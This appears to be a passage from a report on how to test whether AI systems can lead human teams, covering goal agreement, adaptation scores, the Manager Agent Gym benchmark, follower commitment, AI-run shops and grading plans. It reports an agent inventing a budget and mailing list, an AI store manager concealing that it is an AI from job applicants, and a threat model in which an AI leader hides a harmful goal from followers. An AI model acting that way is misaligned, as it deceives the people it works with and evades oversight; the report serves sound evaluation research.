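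Testers should also score whether others can check progress toward the leader's goals. "All 12 tills work by noon on Friday" is easier to check than "the store is welcoming again". Testers could write several fictional progress reports, ask independent checkers which of the leader's goals each report meets, and score the share of cases in which the checkers agree. This score means little unless the leader also found the constraints, because a goal such as painting the front door by Friday can be easy to check but useless.

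### Whether followers state the same goal

A goal coordinates a group only if the members understand it the same way. Testers can check this by questioning each follower separately.

| Question | Leader's goal | Follower A | Follower B | Follower C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When must the store open? | Friday noon | Friday noon | Friday noon | Saturday |
| How many tills must work? | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
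| When are the freezers ready? | After 24 hours of cold | After 24 hours of cold | When they are on | After 24 hours of cold |
| How much overtime can the crews work? | 60 hours | Doesn't know | 60 hours | Doesn't know |

The followers match the leader's goal in 8 of 12 answers, or 67 percent. They agree with each other less often. Three pairs of followers and four questions make 12 comparisons, and the pairs give the same answer in 5 of them, or 42 percent. Testers need both numbers, because followers who all thought the opening was on Saturday would agree perfectly and open a day late. Testers should also look at the individual mistakes. Follower B's mistake is probably the most expensive, because he would let the frozen food in too early.

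AI followers can often repeat the leader's message word for word, so testers should ask them to apply the goal instead. For example, a tester could ask whether the ice cream delivery should go ahead if it is Thursday evening and the freezers have been on for two hours.

In a safety argument, low agreement among followers about the overall goal is weak evidence that a system can't lead, because a leader with a harmful goal has good reason to hide it from them. So testers should also ask each follower separately about their own part, such as what to deliver, to whom and by when.

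### Real changes and false alarms

Tests of adaptation should mix real changes, which make the current plan worse than some alternative, with false alarms, which look serious but leave the current plan the best one. If every event requires a new plan, a leader who changes the plan constantly will get full marks. At the supermarket, the freezer supplier's bankruptcy is a real change, while a storm forecast is a false alarm if all the remaining work is indoors.

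The table compares two invented models with a leader who never changes the plan and one who changes it after every alarm. Each faces 20 real changes and 20 false alarms. Ignoring a real change sets the store back three days, and changing the plan needlessly sets it back one.

| Leader | Real changes acted on (hits) | False alarms acted on | Hit rate − false-alarm rate | Days lost in the test | Days lost per 100 alarms, if 10 are real |
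|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes the plan | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Always changes the plan | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Model A | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.60 | 16 | 24 |
| Model B | 12 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.55 | 25 | 16.5 |

The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is zero for both leaders who don't distinguish real changes from false alarms. The difference is about the same for Model A as for Model B, but which model loses fewer days depends on how common real changes are. Model A loses fewer in the test, where half the alarms are real, but it wastes so many days on false alarms that Model B does better when only a tenth are real. Testers should report both rates, so that others can apply them to the project they are worried about.

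How readily a model changes plans may also depend on a single sentence in its instructions, such as "don't change the plan unless you are sure". Testers should try several versions of the instructions before concluding that a model changes plans too rarely or too often to lead well.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) shows why tests should count needless changes of plan. Its AI agent worked with a partner and replanned only when the partner's behavior contradicted its expectations. In most settings, it replanned only a few times per episode. Simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, earned similar rewards but typically produced anywhere from tens to more than a hundred new plans. A test that measured only reward would score these methods about equally, although a human team would find a hundred changes of plan exhausting.

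Existing benchmarks cover parts of such a test. According to *When Tools Fail* (2026), few of them isolate how well agents recover from errors and failures. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks in which a tool that worked earlier stops working, and others with tools that look relevant but are useless. These useless tools can make a model fail a task it would otherwise get right, but they aren't false alarms, because they don't suggest that anything has changed.

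### Comparing the result with the best remaining plan

Changing the plan after a real change isn't enough, because the new plan may be worse than the old one. Testers can score the result by re-optimizing the plan after the change, which means calculating the best plan still available from that moment:

adaptation score = (delay under the old plan − actual delay) ÷ (delay under the old plan − delay under the best new plan).

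Suppose the freezer supplier goes bankrupt. The store would open ten days late under the old plan and two days late under the best new one. A leader who gets it open four days late scores (10 − 4) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.75. A leader who keeps the old plan scores 0, and one whose changes delay the opening further gets a negative score. Judging the leader by the original opening date would be unfair because nobody could still meet it.

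The best new plan should be based only on information the leader had or could have found, and it should include the cost of switching, such as cancellation fees. After a false alarm, the old plan is still the best one, so the formula would divide by zero. In that case, testers should count the days wasted by a needless change.

Sometimes an agent should stop instead of making a new plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) presents a model in which repairing a plan becomes less valuable as the disruption grows. In this model, if starting again is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the plan after a small disruption and abandon it after a large one.

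Good planning can also make a change unnecessary. A leader who ordered half the freezers from another company may not need a new plan when the first supplier fails, and testers shouldn't count keeping her plan as a failure to adapt. They have to check each leader's plan separately to see whether an event undermines it.

### Manager Agent Gym

*Manager Agent Gym*, a simulator that the London company DeepFlow released in October 2025, tests an AI manager on whole projects. It has 20 workflows, including launching an airline route, recalling a product and negotiating a contract. Each starts with a set of tasks, their dependencies, and a team of AI workers and simulated humans. A simulated client, called the stakeholder, can answer the manager's questions. The manager can assign and split tasks, add dependencies and send messages.

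*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* defines five measures.

| Measure | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|
| Goal achievement | A language model checks 10 to 25 deliverables, and critical ones are worth more points |
| Constraint adherence | The score is 0 if the team breaks a hard constraint, which also ends the project; otherwise each broken soft constraint costs points |
| Preference alignment | Scores for qualities such as speed, cost and compliance, weighted by how much the client cares about each |
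| Stakeholder management | How responsive, proactive and clear the manager is with the client; 0 if they never communicate |
| Completion time | Simulated hours until the project ends or reaches the limit |

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as the manager under three conditions, running each workflow five times in each condition. In the random condition, GPT-5 filled in the details of a randomly chosen kind of action at every step. In step-by-step management, it reasoned about what to do next based on the state of the project. In the third condition, it read the tasks and the workers' skills at the start and assigned all the tasks at once. No manager could take more than 100 actions. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

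| How GPT-5 managed | Goal achievement | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step by step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start achieved the most, although it never looked at the project again. It did especially well in projects that required a lot of action, such as airline launches and marketing campaigns, where its goal score was 0.37 higher than the step-by-step manager's. It was also faster in 16 of the 20 workflows. But it followed constraints less well. In work with many documents and audits, it scored 0.42 for constraints, compared with the step-by-step manager's 0.58.

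The benchmark tests goal-setting only lightly, because the manager starts with a list of tasks. Its simulated client is still the closest existing equivalent to the people who know the supermarket's hidden constraints. The scoring gives the manager some credit for clarifying what the client wants, but it also penalizes messages, which could discourage the manager from asking.

### Poor adaptation or a reward for haste

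These results could mean that GPT-5 is bad at adapting plans. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* suggests that a manager's interventions can do harm, and attributes the delays to tasks that had to wait for humans. Step-by-step projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average. GPT-5 may also have caused some of the waiting, since it added 234 dependencies between tasks.

But when GPT-5 worked step by step, about three quarters of its recorded actions assigned a single task rather than adapting the plan. In the published log of one project, a report on a bank's capital, 24 of the first 30 actions were assignments, and none was a message to the client. The other manager made all its assignments in one move. Step-by-step GPT-5 could also assign tasks in bulk, but only to a single worker. So some of the gap may come from assigning work slowly rather than from bad decisions about when to change the plan.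 The limit of 100 actions is probably not the main cause, because GPT-5 took only about 39 actions per run if the published counts cover all 100 step-by-step runs.

The measures also overstate the value of finishing quickly. The random manager's projects ended after only 2.7 hours, but its teams had completed none of their tasks, so a short completion time is not by itself a sign of good management. These teams still scored 0.14 for goals and 0.43 for constraints. A manager can apparently get much of the constraint score without completing any tasks, since a team that does no work has fewer chances to break a rule. Assigning everything at the start scored 0.37 higher than the random manager on goals but only 0.04 higher on constraints, while step-by-step management scored 0.18 higher on goals and 0.16 higher on constraints. Which is better depends on how much each constraint matters to the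 project. If an airline launches a route without a safety approval, for example, the other goals it met count for little.

In the benchmark, workers join and leave, and in some workflows the client's priority shifts from speed to quality to compliance. But the goal score depends on a fixed list of deliverables, so a manager could ignore every change in the client's priorities and still get full marks for goals. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-5's style of managing slowed its teams down, but they provide little evidence about whether it could recognize when a plan had to change.

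Researchers could separate the explanations by running each workflow with and without the changes. If step-by-step management helps a team adapt, it should compare more favorably with assigning everything at the start when there are changes than when there are none. Researchers could also test a manager that assigns everything at once and then intervenes step by step. If that manager did best, slow assignment was probably the main problem.

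Waiting for a manager also hurts performance outside this simulator. The managed teams that Wang and colleagues tested on real computing tasks fell behind at every time budget.

Simulated hours are a weaker basis for conclusions. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a different simulator, which predicts, without running the agents, how well a plan for a team of AI agents will work. Across six models, its overall scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real teams' work. Its simulated times correlated at −0.26 with real times, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six models. Even the quality result is fragile, because leaving out one model lowers the correlation to 0.42. DeepFlow's simulator may track time better, but developers shouldn't assume that it does.

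### Results for newer models

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with much more capable models, so these scores don't show what current systems are unable to do. As of April 2026, DeepFlow's project page had instructions for running the benchmark but no results for newer models, and nobody else appears to have published any.

The original study suggests that better models would achieve more. The researchers repeated the step-by-step test with GPT-4.1, an older model without GPT-5's training in reasoning. GPT-5 split up tasks about 14 times as often and achieved more of the goals, while GPT-4.1 sent more than twice as many messages and kept checking on progress. The two models followed constraints and dealt with the client about equally well, so better reasoning didn't improve every part of managing.

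The closest test with newer models is ClawArena-Team, a delegation benchmark. Before 44 of its 258 rounds, files are added or replaced in ways that change later answers. Xiong and colleagues found that the models acting as managers, some released in 2026, sometimes kept relying on outdated information. Hardly any model got every round of a scenario right. But every update matters, so the benchmark can't show whether a manager would also overreact to updates that don't.

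In one product-launch scenario, the manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never made it in the document it had to deliver. A test that only checked whether the manager had noticed the change would have counted this as a success. Testers should look for each change in the finished work and question the followers again to find out whether anyone told them about it.

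## Keeping people committed

Even a well-revised plan fails if the people carrying it out leave or stop trying. AI researchers have measured the ability to keep people committed less than the other components of leadership. Simulated followers are little help because they don't get tired or leave for better jobs, so most of the evidence has to come from human followers.

### Commitment, compliance, agreement and liking

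Commitment is a person's willingness to keep working toward a goal when stopping would be easier or pay better. A clerk at the flooded supermarket who restocks shelves only while the manager is watching is complying. If he thinks the store should open by Friday but goes home early on Thursday, he agrees with the goal without being committed to it. He may also like the manager, perhaps for letting him leave early, without being committed to reopening the store.

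Testers can measure agreement and liking with a questionnaire, but commitment shows only when it costs something.

| Behavior | What testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Staying when a better offer appears | Offer each follower money to leave the project | The lowest offer that each would accept |
| Working when unobserved | Let the leader check the work on some days only | Output on unchecked days as a share of output on checked days |
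| Keeping a promise after a setback | Delay the project after followers have promised a result | The share of promises that followers still keep |
| Recruiting others | Mention that the project needs people, without paying for referrals | How many recruits turn up and stay |

The first measure of commitment is the lowest weekly payment a follower would take to leave. Testers can ask each follower for this figure, then draw an offer at random. Followers whose figure is no higher than the offer leave and get the full offer, and the rest stay. Followers do best by answering honestly, because their answer affects whether they leave but not how much they would get.

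Suppose followers led by a model would leave for an average offer of £30 a week, while equally paid followers without a leader would leave for £12. The model's leadership is then worth £18 per person per week. An AI system that is bad at inspiring people could get the same result by paying each of them £18 more a week.

The second measure needs care online, because a follower working from home could look hardworking by handing the job to a chatbot. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and reports that the models could solve most of them accurately at negligible cost.

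### The weak-link game

People sometimes stop trying because they expect others to stop. Economists study this with the weak-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group.

Suppose four clerks each have an aisle to restock, and the store can't open until all four aisles are full. Each clerk chooses to work zero, one or two hours of overtime. An hour of overtime costs a clerk the equivalent of £5 in tiredness, and the bonus depends on whoever works least:

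payoff = £10 + £6 × lowest overtime in the group − £5 × own overtime.

| Own overtime | Lowest is 0 hours | Lowest is 1 hour | Lowest is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | £10 | – | – |
| 1 hour | £5 | £11 | – |
| 2 hours | £0 | £6 | £12 |

All four clerks do best if everyone works two hours of overtime. But a clerk who works them alone gets nothing, so a group that has fallen to zero hours tends to stay there. *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) notes that economists used to consider such problems trivial.

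Suppose a clerk thinks there is a probability p that all three colleagues will work two hours, and that otherwise at least one will work none. Working two hours then pays her an average of £12 × p, compared with a certain £10 for working none. The overtime is worthwhile only if p is above 10/12, or about 83 percent. If her colleagues decide independently, she has to be about 94 percent sure of each one.

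A manager can change her decision in two ways. The manager can raise the bonus from £6 to £10 per hour. Two hours of shared effort then pay £20, so she needs to be only 50 percent sure that the others will work. Or the manager can keep the bonus at £6 and convince her that they will.

Experiments support both methods. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper let groups fall into low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When the researchers later lowered the reward, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there. The raise may therefore have worked partly as a signal to expect more of each other.

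In a second study, *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2007), participants playing managers could change the bonus and send messages. Without a manager's intervention, groups always fell into low effort. Messages were better than bonuses at raising effort again. The most effective messages asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were well paid.

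Any current language model could write such a message, so an AI leader's success in this game would not be surprising. The game is also easier than many real projects, because nobody gains by slacking once everyone else is working hard. In a real project, a specialist with a better job offer gains by leaving, however much she trusts her colleagues. Testers could make the game harder by offering each player a rising payment to quit between rounds.

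The players should be people, because a bonus that motivates a human group may do nothing for simulated followers. Belotti and colleagues found that telling language models they would earn money had no effect on their performance.

### Leadership style

Most research on how leaders motivate people relies on questionnaires in which followers describe their leader. Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision and pay attention to each person's development, while transactional leaders offer rewards for results.

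Judge and Piccolo (2004) pooled 87 sources in *Transformational and Transactional Leadership*. On average, good outcomes had a correlation of 0.44 with transformational leadership and 0.39 with rewarding results. Transformational leadership correlated at 0.71 with followers' satisfaction with the leader and at 0.53 with their motivation, but at only 0.26 with the performance of the group or organization. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2011), in *Transformational Leadership and Performance Across Criteria and Levels*, found that it had a stronger link with voluntary contributions, such as helping colleagues, than with performance on assigned tasks, as one would expect if it increases commitment.

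The higher correlations are probably inflated, because followers often rate both the leader and their own feelings. *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic–Transformational Leadership Research* (van Knippenberg and Sitkin, 2013) makes the more basic criticism that the questionnaires mix what leaders do with the effects they have. One common item is whether the leader makes people proud to be associated with him or her. A follower can agree only if the leader has already inspired that pride, so the score will correlate with motivation even if nobody knows which behavior produced it.

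An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the behavior at random. In *"Just Words? Just Speeches?"* (2022), Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues had temporary workers listen to either a standard speech or a charismatic one. Those who heard the charismatic speech produced about 17 percent more, an effect comparable to strong financial incentives. An AI system could also write a charismatic speech, but a study with one speech before a short job can't show whether people would still be working hard two months later.

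### A single act and weeks of work

The strongest evidence that AI systems can get people to act is the donation experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues published as a preprint in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity in earlier years. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of its lead in the amount donated came from larger gifts. The conversations had a median length of ten minutes. Afterward, participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers for leading them from small commitments to larger ones, and 15 points higher for getting them to plan how they would act.

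The AI's influence faded within months, but human influence faded too. The canvassers' effect on a new decision to give also became undetectable. In the attitude experiments, the AI kept 14 percent of its original effect, while the human persuaders kept 5 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, a question that matters more for leadership.

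Over a long project, a small difference in how often people quit can greatly change the chance that a team stays together. Suppose the harmful project that needs five specialists takes 12 weeks. If each has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any week, the chance that all five stay to the end is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. With a weekly risk of 1 percent, it is 55 percent. Testers can't tell these rates apart in an afternoon, but if they followed 50 people for six weeks, they would expect about 13 to quit at the higher rate and 3 at the lower one.

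A project can succeed despite a high quitting rate if its leader can replace people quickly, for example by hiring another electrician when the first one leaves. Testers should therefore measure how long it takes to replace people as well as how many quit.

### AI managers with human employees

Workers may resist harsh treatment less when it comes from an AI manager than from a human one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The AI gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, yet workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not fall. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to being judged by an AI, and warn that this weaker reaction could allow "silent exploitation".

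The result counts against the assumption that people will always work less willingly for an AI. But the AI in this experiment only evaluated and paid people for production tasks, which is just part of leading them. Staying motivated at work is also different from turning down a better job.

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, provides months of evidence on how an AI agent keeps people committed. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop with a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna hired two people. According to *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026), Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but got one of them to come in at the last minute.

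Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts by August 2026. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes logs in which the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45 and Luna replied that this was "no problem at all". The employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna proposed a formal warning only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own handbook. The lab then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and Luna recommended dismissal. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

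The accounts disagree about what Luna had done before the firing. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, but in logs quoted by Mint, Luna found no earlier formal step on file. If there were warnings, Luna apparently had no memory of them. The accounts also disagree about which model Luna ran on. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an Andon Labs post quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model running at the time.

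This is good evidence that Luna failed to enforce a rule for months, and the lab's co-founder thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. It only weakly supports the claim that AI systems can't keep people committed, because the case involves one employee and nobody knows how punctual that person would have been under a human manager. The failure may also be easy to fix, since a simple program could show Luna its handbook every morning, so a developer can't base a safety argument on it.

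Luna also can't be credited with anyone staying, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. They had reason to stay whatever they thought of their manager. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV, and a business without an outside backer might eventually have stopped paying them. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. The lab therefore has a commercial interest in publishing the most entertaining episodes.

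Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help. According to the lab's account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, and the baristas eventually displayed its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. They had evidently lost some respect for Mona's judgment, but people often make fun of a manager and still do their jobs, so testers should measure commitment by missed shifts rather than by jokes.

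### Volunteers at an AI-organized event

Volunteers are better evidence of commitment than employees because pay can't explain why they stay. In 2025, four AI agents in AI Digest's AI Village project had about a month to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people attended the event in a San Francisco park.

The agents were poor organizers. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the group spent four days looking for the list, even though several humans told them it had never existed. When the agents still had no venue after 20 days, the people running the project told them to pick a park. They also provided someone to stream the event.

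But the agents did find a host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed to help. Before that led to anything, Larissa Schiavo volunteered in response to a post by another Claude model. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes repeatedly asking the agents for instructions. The day before the event, she wrote that she would be there at 6:30 and was still waiting for the guide. She went without confirmation, and the slides arrived at 6:08 that evening.

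Schiavo kept her promise after a setback, which is one of the behaviors in the table above. But the agents had caused the setback, and they did little to keep her committed. She and the others may have come mainly because an event organized by AI agents was novel. To separate the organizers' skill from the novelty, testers would need to compare several AI organizers, or have people organize similar events while guests believe an AI might be in charge. The guests also had to come only once. To show they could hold a group together, the agents would have needed to bring the same people back for several weeks.

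The models involved are now old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes like inventing a mailing list. The event is still a reason not to judge a leader's effect on people by the quality of its planning, because 23 people came even though these agents planned badly.

### Consent and disclosure

Followers in a test have to know what they are agreeing to, but full information can change how they behave. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained participants' informed consent and approval from review boards at the University of Oxford and AISI. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they avoided asking participants about it because the question could have affected later conversations.

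Not disclosing that an AI is an AI is easier to justify for a ten-minute chat than for a job, because someone deciding whether to take a job has a strong interest in knowing who will manage them. According to SFist, Luna did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it revealed it was an AI only when pressed, for instance when candidates asked it to turn on its camera.

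If volunteers consent to the possibility of an AI leader and testers tell only half of them which kind they have, as in the validation study proposed for simulated followers, testers can also measure the effect of disclosure:

effect of disclosure = share who finish when told − share who finish when not told.

It is hard to predict whether telling followers that their leader is an AI would raise or lower the share who finish a project. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Followers might still feel less loyalty to an AI over a long project, or they might resent its criticism less, as Dong and colleagues' results suggest. If 70 percent finish when they don't know their leader is an AI and 55 percent finish when they do, a developer should use the 70 percent figure in a safety argument, because a system with a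 harmful goal could hide that it is an AI. If disclosure raised the share instead, the developer should use the figure for followers who knew.

The work should be harmless and worth doing, such as cataloguing old photographs for a museum. Followers must be free to quit at any time without losing the pay they have earned. This protects them and makes the results more informative, because people who can't afford to leave may look committed when they are staying only for the money.

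Some of the behavioral measures need extra safeguards. Researchers have to honor the offers they make to people who leave. They should tell followers beforehand that the project may include planned setbacks, and explain afterwards which ones they staged. Recruits haven't consented when a friend first mentions the project, so researchers should contact them before the AI leader does.

Andon Labs' guaranteed pay would be a sensible protection in any such test, but it means the leader can't threaten to cut wages. Testers will also forbid lies and intimidation, so a model that fails to keep people committed under these rules might still succeed where they don't apply.

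## Grading plans that have no correct answer

Testers can count how many followers stay with a project, but they can't measure the quality of a written plan as directly. They can't compute the best plan the way they can compute the best assignment of workers to jobs. They have to rely on expert opinion, simulations or the eventual outcome, any of which can mislead them.

### Why the outcome is a poor guide

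Nobody carries out most of the plans that models write in tests, and luck can decide the result of a plan that is tried only once. Suppose a good plan for reopening the flooded supermarket would succeed 70 percent of the time and a bad plan 40 percent. If one store tries the good plan once and a similar store tries the bad one once, there is a 42 percent chance that only the good plan succeeds, a 12 percent chance that only the bad one does, and a 46 percent chance that both succeed or both fail.

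*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that companies gain an advantage through luck or foresight, and that they control only foresight. A fair grade should therefore depend on what the planner could have known, as it does when a leader assigns workers whose skills are hidden.

### Error and real disagreement

Suppose three experts rate two plans from 1 to 9. Plan A gets 5, 5 and 5, while Plan B gets 1, 5 and 9. Both average 5, but the experts agree that Plan A is mediocre, whereas Plan B may be excellent or terrible.

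Experts' ratings of a plan can differ because of error. An expert might misread a date, or rate the same plan differently a week later. Experts can also disagree because of their values or their theories about what works. One might give Plan B a 1 because the crews have to work through two nights, while another gives it a 9 because it opens the store soonest. Two experts who both care only about speed could still disagree about whether tired crews make expensive mistakes. Collecting more ratings reduces error, but it can't settle which values or theory the graders should use.

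To separate error from stable disagreement, testers can have each expert rate the same plans again a few weeks later. If an expert's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.9 but different experts' ratings correlate at only 0.4, most of the disagreement is stable, and testers should ask for the experts' reasons. If both correlations are about 0.4, most of the disagreement is error.

Experts also disagree more when they lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by physicians about whether AI systems' answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13 percent, about as often as when nothing was uncertain. This is a reason to give graders a detailed scenario,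 although missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it's impossible to tell from the data how much of the remaining variation was error.

Experts on business ideas can disagree even more. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 expert scores for some 300 product ideas. Each score had a written definition, but agreement was often close to chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.48 for the market size of ideas about language technology, but −0.28 for the technical validity of ideas in materials chemistry.

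Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts had different but consistent standards. Their best evidence is that a language model usually predicted an expert's scores better after seeing that expert's other scores than after seeing other experts' scores. They also argue that experts agreed more about which ideas were above average. This argument is weaker because they didn't correct the overlap between the experts' selections for chance. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33, and some of the reported values are close to that.

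In a safety argument, the 9 for Plan B matters more than the average of 5, because it shows that at least one expert thinks the plan would work, so testers should publish individual ratings as well as averages.

### How many experts a panel needs

When experts disagree mainly through error, averaging their ratings helps. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

panel reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

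where k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. If r is 0.4, five raters have a reliability of 5 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77.

Ratings can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of their reliability. Using five raters instead of one raises this ceiling from 0.63 to 0.88.

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with an outcome |
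|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A reliability of 0.4 for one rater is realistic. In the HealthBench data, physicians judged that an answer met the criterion 77 percent of the time. Two physicians who said yes at random at that rate would disagree about 35.4 percent of the time, while real pairs disagreed about 22 percent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore 1 − 22 ÷ 35.4, or 0.38.

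The formula holds only if the raters' errors are independent. Averaging reduces independent errors but not a bias that all the raters share. Suppose the true quality of plans has a variance of 2, a shared taste for polished writing adds a variance of 2, and each rater's own error adds 6. The raters agree partly because they like the same writing, so a tester would calculate a reliability of (2 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4, for one rater and 0.77 for five. But if polish has nothing to do with quality, the ceiling for five raters is √(2 ÷ (2 + 2 + 6/5)), or 0.62 instead of 0.88. Even a thousand raters would raise it only to 0.71. Recruiting experts from different professions may help, since they are less likely to share every bias.

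### Constraint checks and rubrics

The easiest way to grade a plan, and one that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, is to check whether it breaks any constraints, for example by exceeding the budget or sending one crew to two places at once. A violation can prove that a plan won't work as written, but a plan without violations may still achieve nothing. In Manager Agent Gym, some teams earned points for meeting constraints without completing any tasks.

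A rubric is a list of criteria with a number of points for each. Experts agree more when the criteria are specific. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators agreed 88.4 percent of the time when answering yes-or-no questions about research plans written by language models. *LH-Bench* (2026) compared two rubrics for grading AI agents that turn designs into code. One, written by a language model, had vague levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". The other, written by specialists, had levels that depended on what a grader could see in the record, such as whether the agent created one file before another. Chance-corrected agreement between judges was 0.15 higher with the specialists' rubric than with the language model's.

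A rubric can make graders agree more without making their scores more accurate. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) had language models grade work using criteria they devised themselves, and their scores had an average correlation of about 0.24. Giving the models the same rubric headings, with nothing under them, more than doubled the correlation. A rubric based on one good plan would also penalize a different plan that works just as well. If the grades are meant to support a safety argument, the criteria should come from the risk model.

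### Pairwise comparison

Experts may find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give each a score. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a scale by giving each plan a strength s, so that

probability that graders prefer A to B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

If graders prefer A to B 75 percent of the time, A's strength is three times B's. If they prefer B to C two times out of three, B's strength is twice C's. The model predicts a 6 in 7 chance, or 86 percent, that they will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two plans.

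The strengths are only relative, so the best plan in a bad set could still be useless. Testers can include plans by experienced managers for comparison. The model also assumes that all graders use the same scale. Suppose three experts rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B because they value different things. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model gives all three plans equal strength, which hides the disagreement as an average rating does.

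OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise comparison to grade professional work. Experts from 44 occupations compared unlabeled work, such as spreadsheets, slides and reports, by AI models and by other professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. At that rate, five experts comparing 40 pairs of plans each would need over 200 hours in total.

### Simulations and forecasts

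Testers can reduce the role of luck by simulating a plan many times with different delays, absences and accidents. If the store opens on time in 70 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. More runs narrow that margin, but they can't correct a simulator that underestimates how long freezers take to install. OrchBench's simulated completion times, for example, did not predict real ones.

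Allen and McDonald (2026) used simulation to test strategy in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*. They ran 34 language models through a business exercise called Back Bay Battery, in which players must balance short-term profit against investment in a new technology. According to the project page, *BBB Benchmark*, they masked identifying terms so that models could not recognize the exercise. The results depend on the exercise's assumptions about how markets and technology develop, so a high score does not guarantee good strategy elsewhere.

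Experts can also forecast whether a plan will meet its goal, and testers can score the forecasts later. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. An expert who gives a plan an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If 80 percent of such plans succeed, the average is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50 percent. Experts get the best average score by reporting their true beliefs.

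Forecasts have an advantage over ratings because all forecasters judge the plan by the same goal. An expert who dislikes night work can still predict that the store will open by Friday noon. But testers can score a forecast only if someone carries out the plan. To avoid range restriction, they should choose some of these plans at random, not just the ones experts favor. A forecaster's accuracy on small, harmless projects may also be a poor predictor of their accuracy on large ones.

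### Keys that keep the spread of opinion

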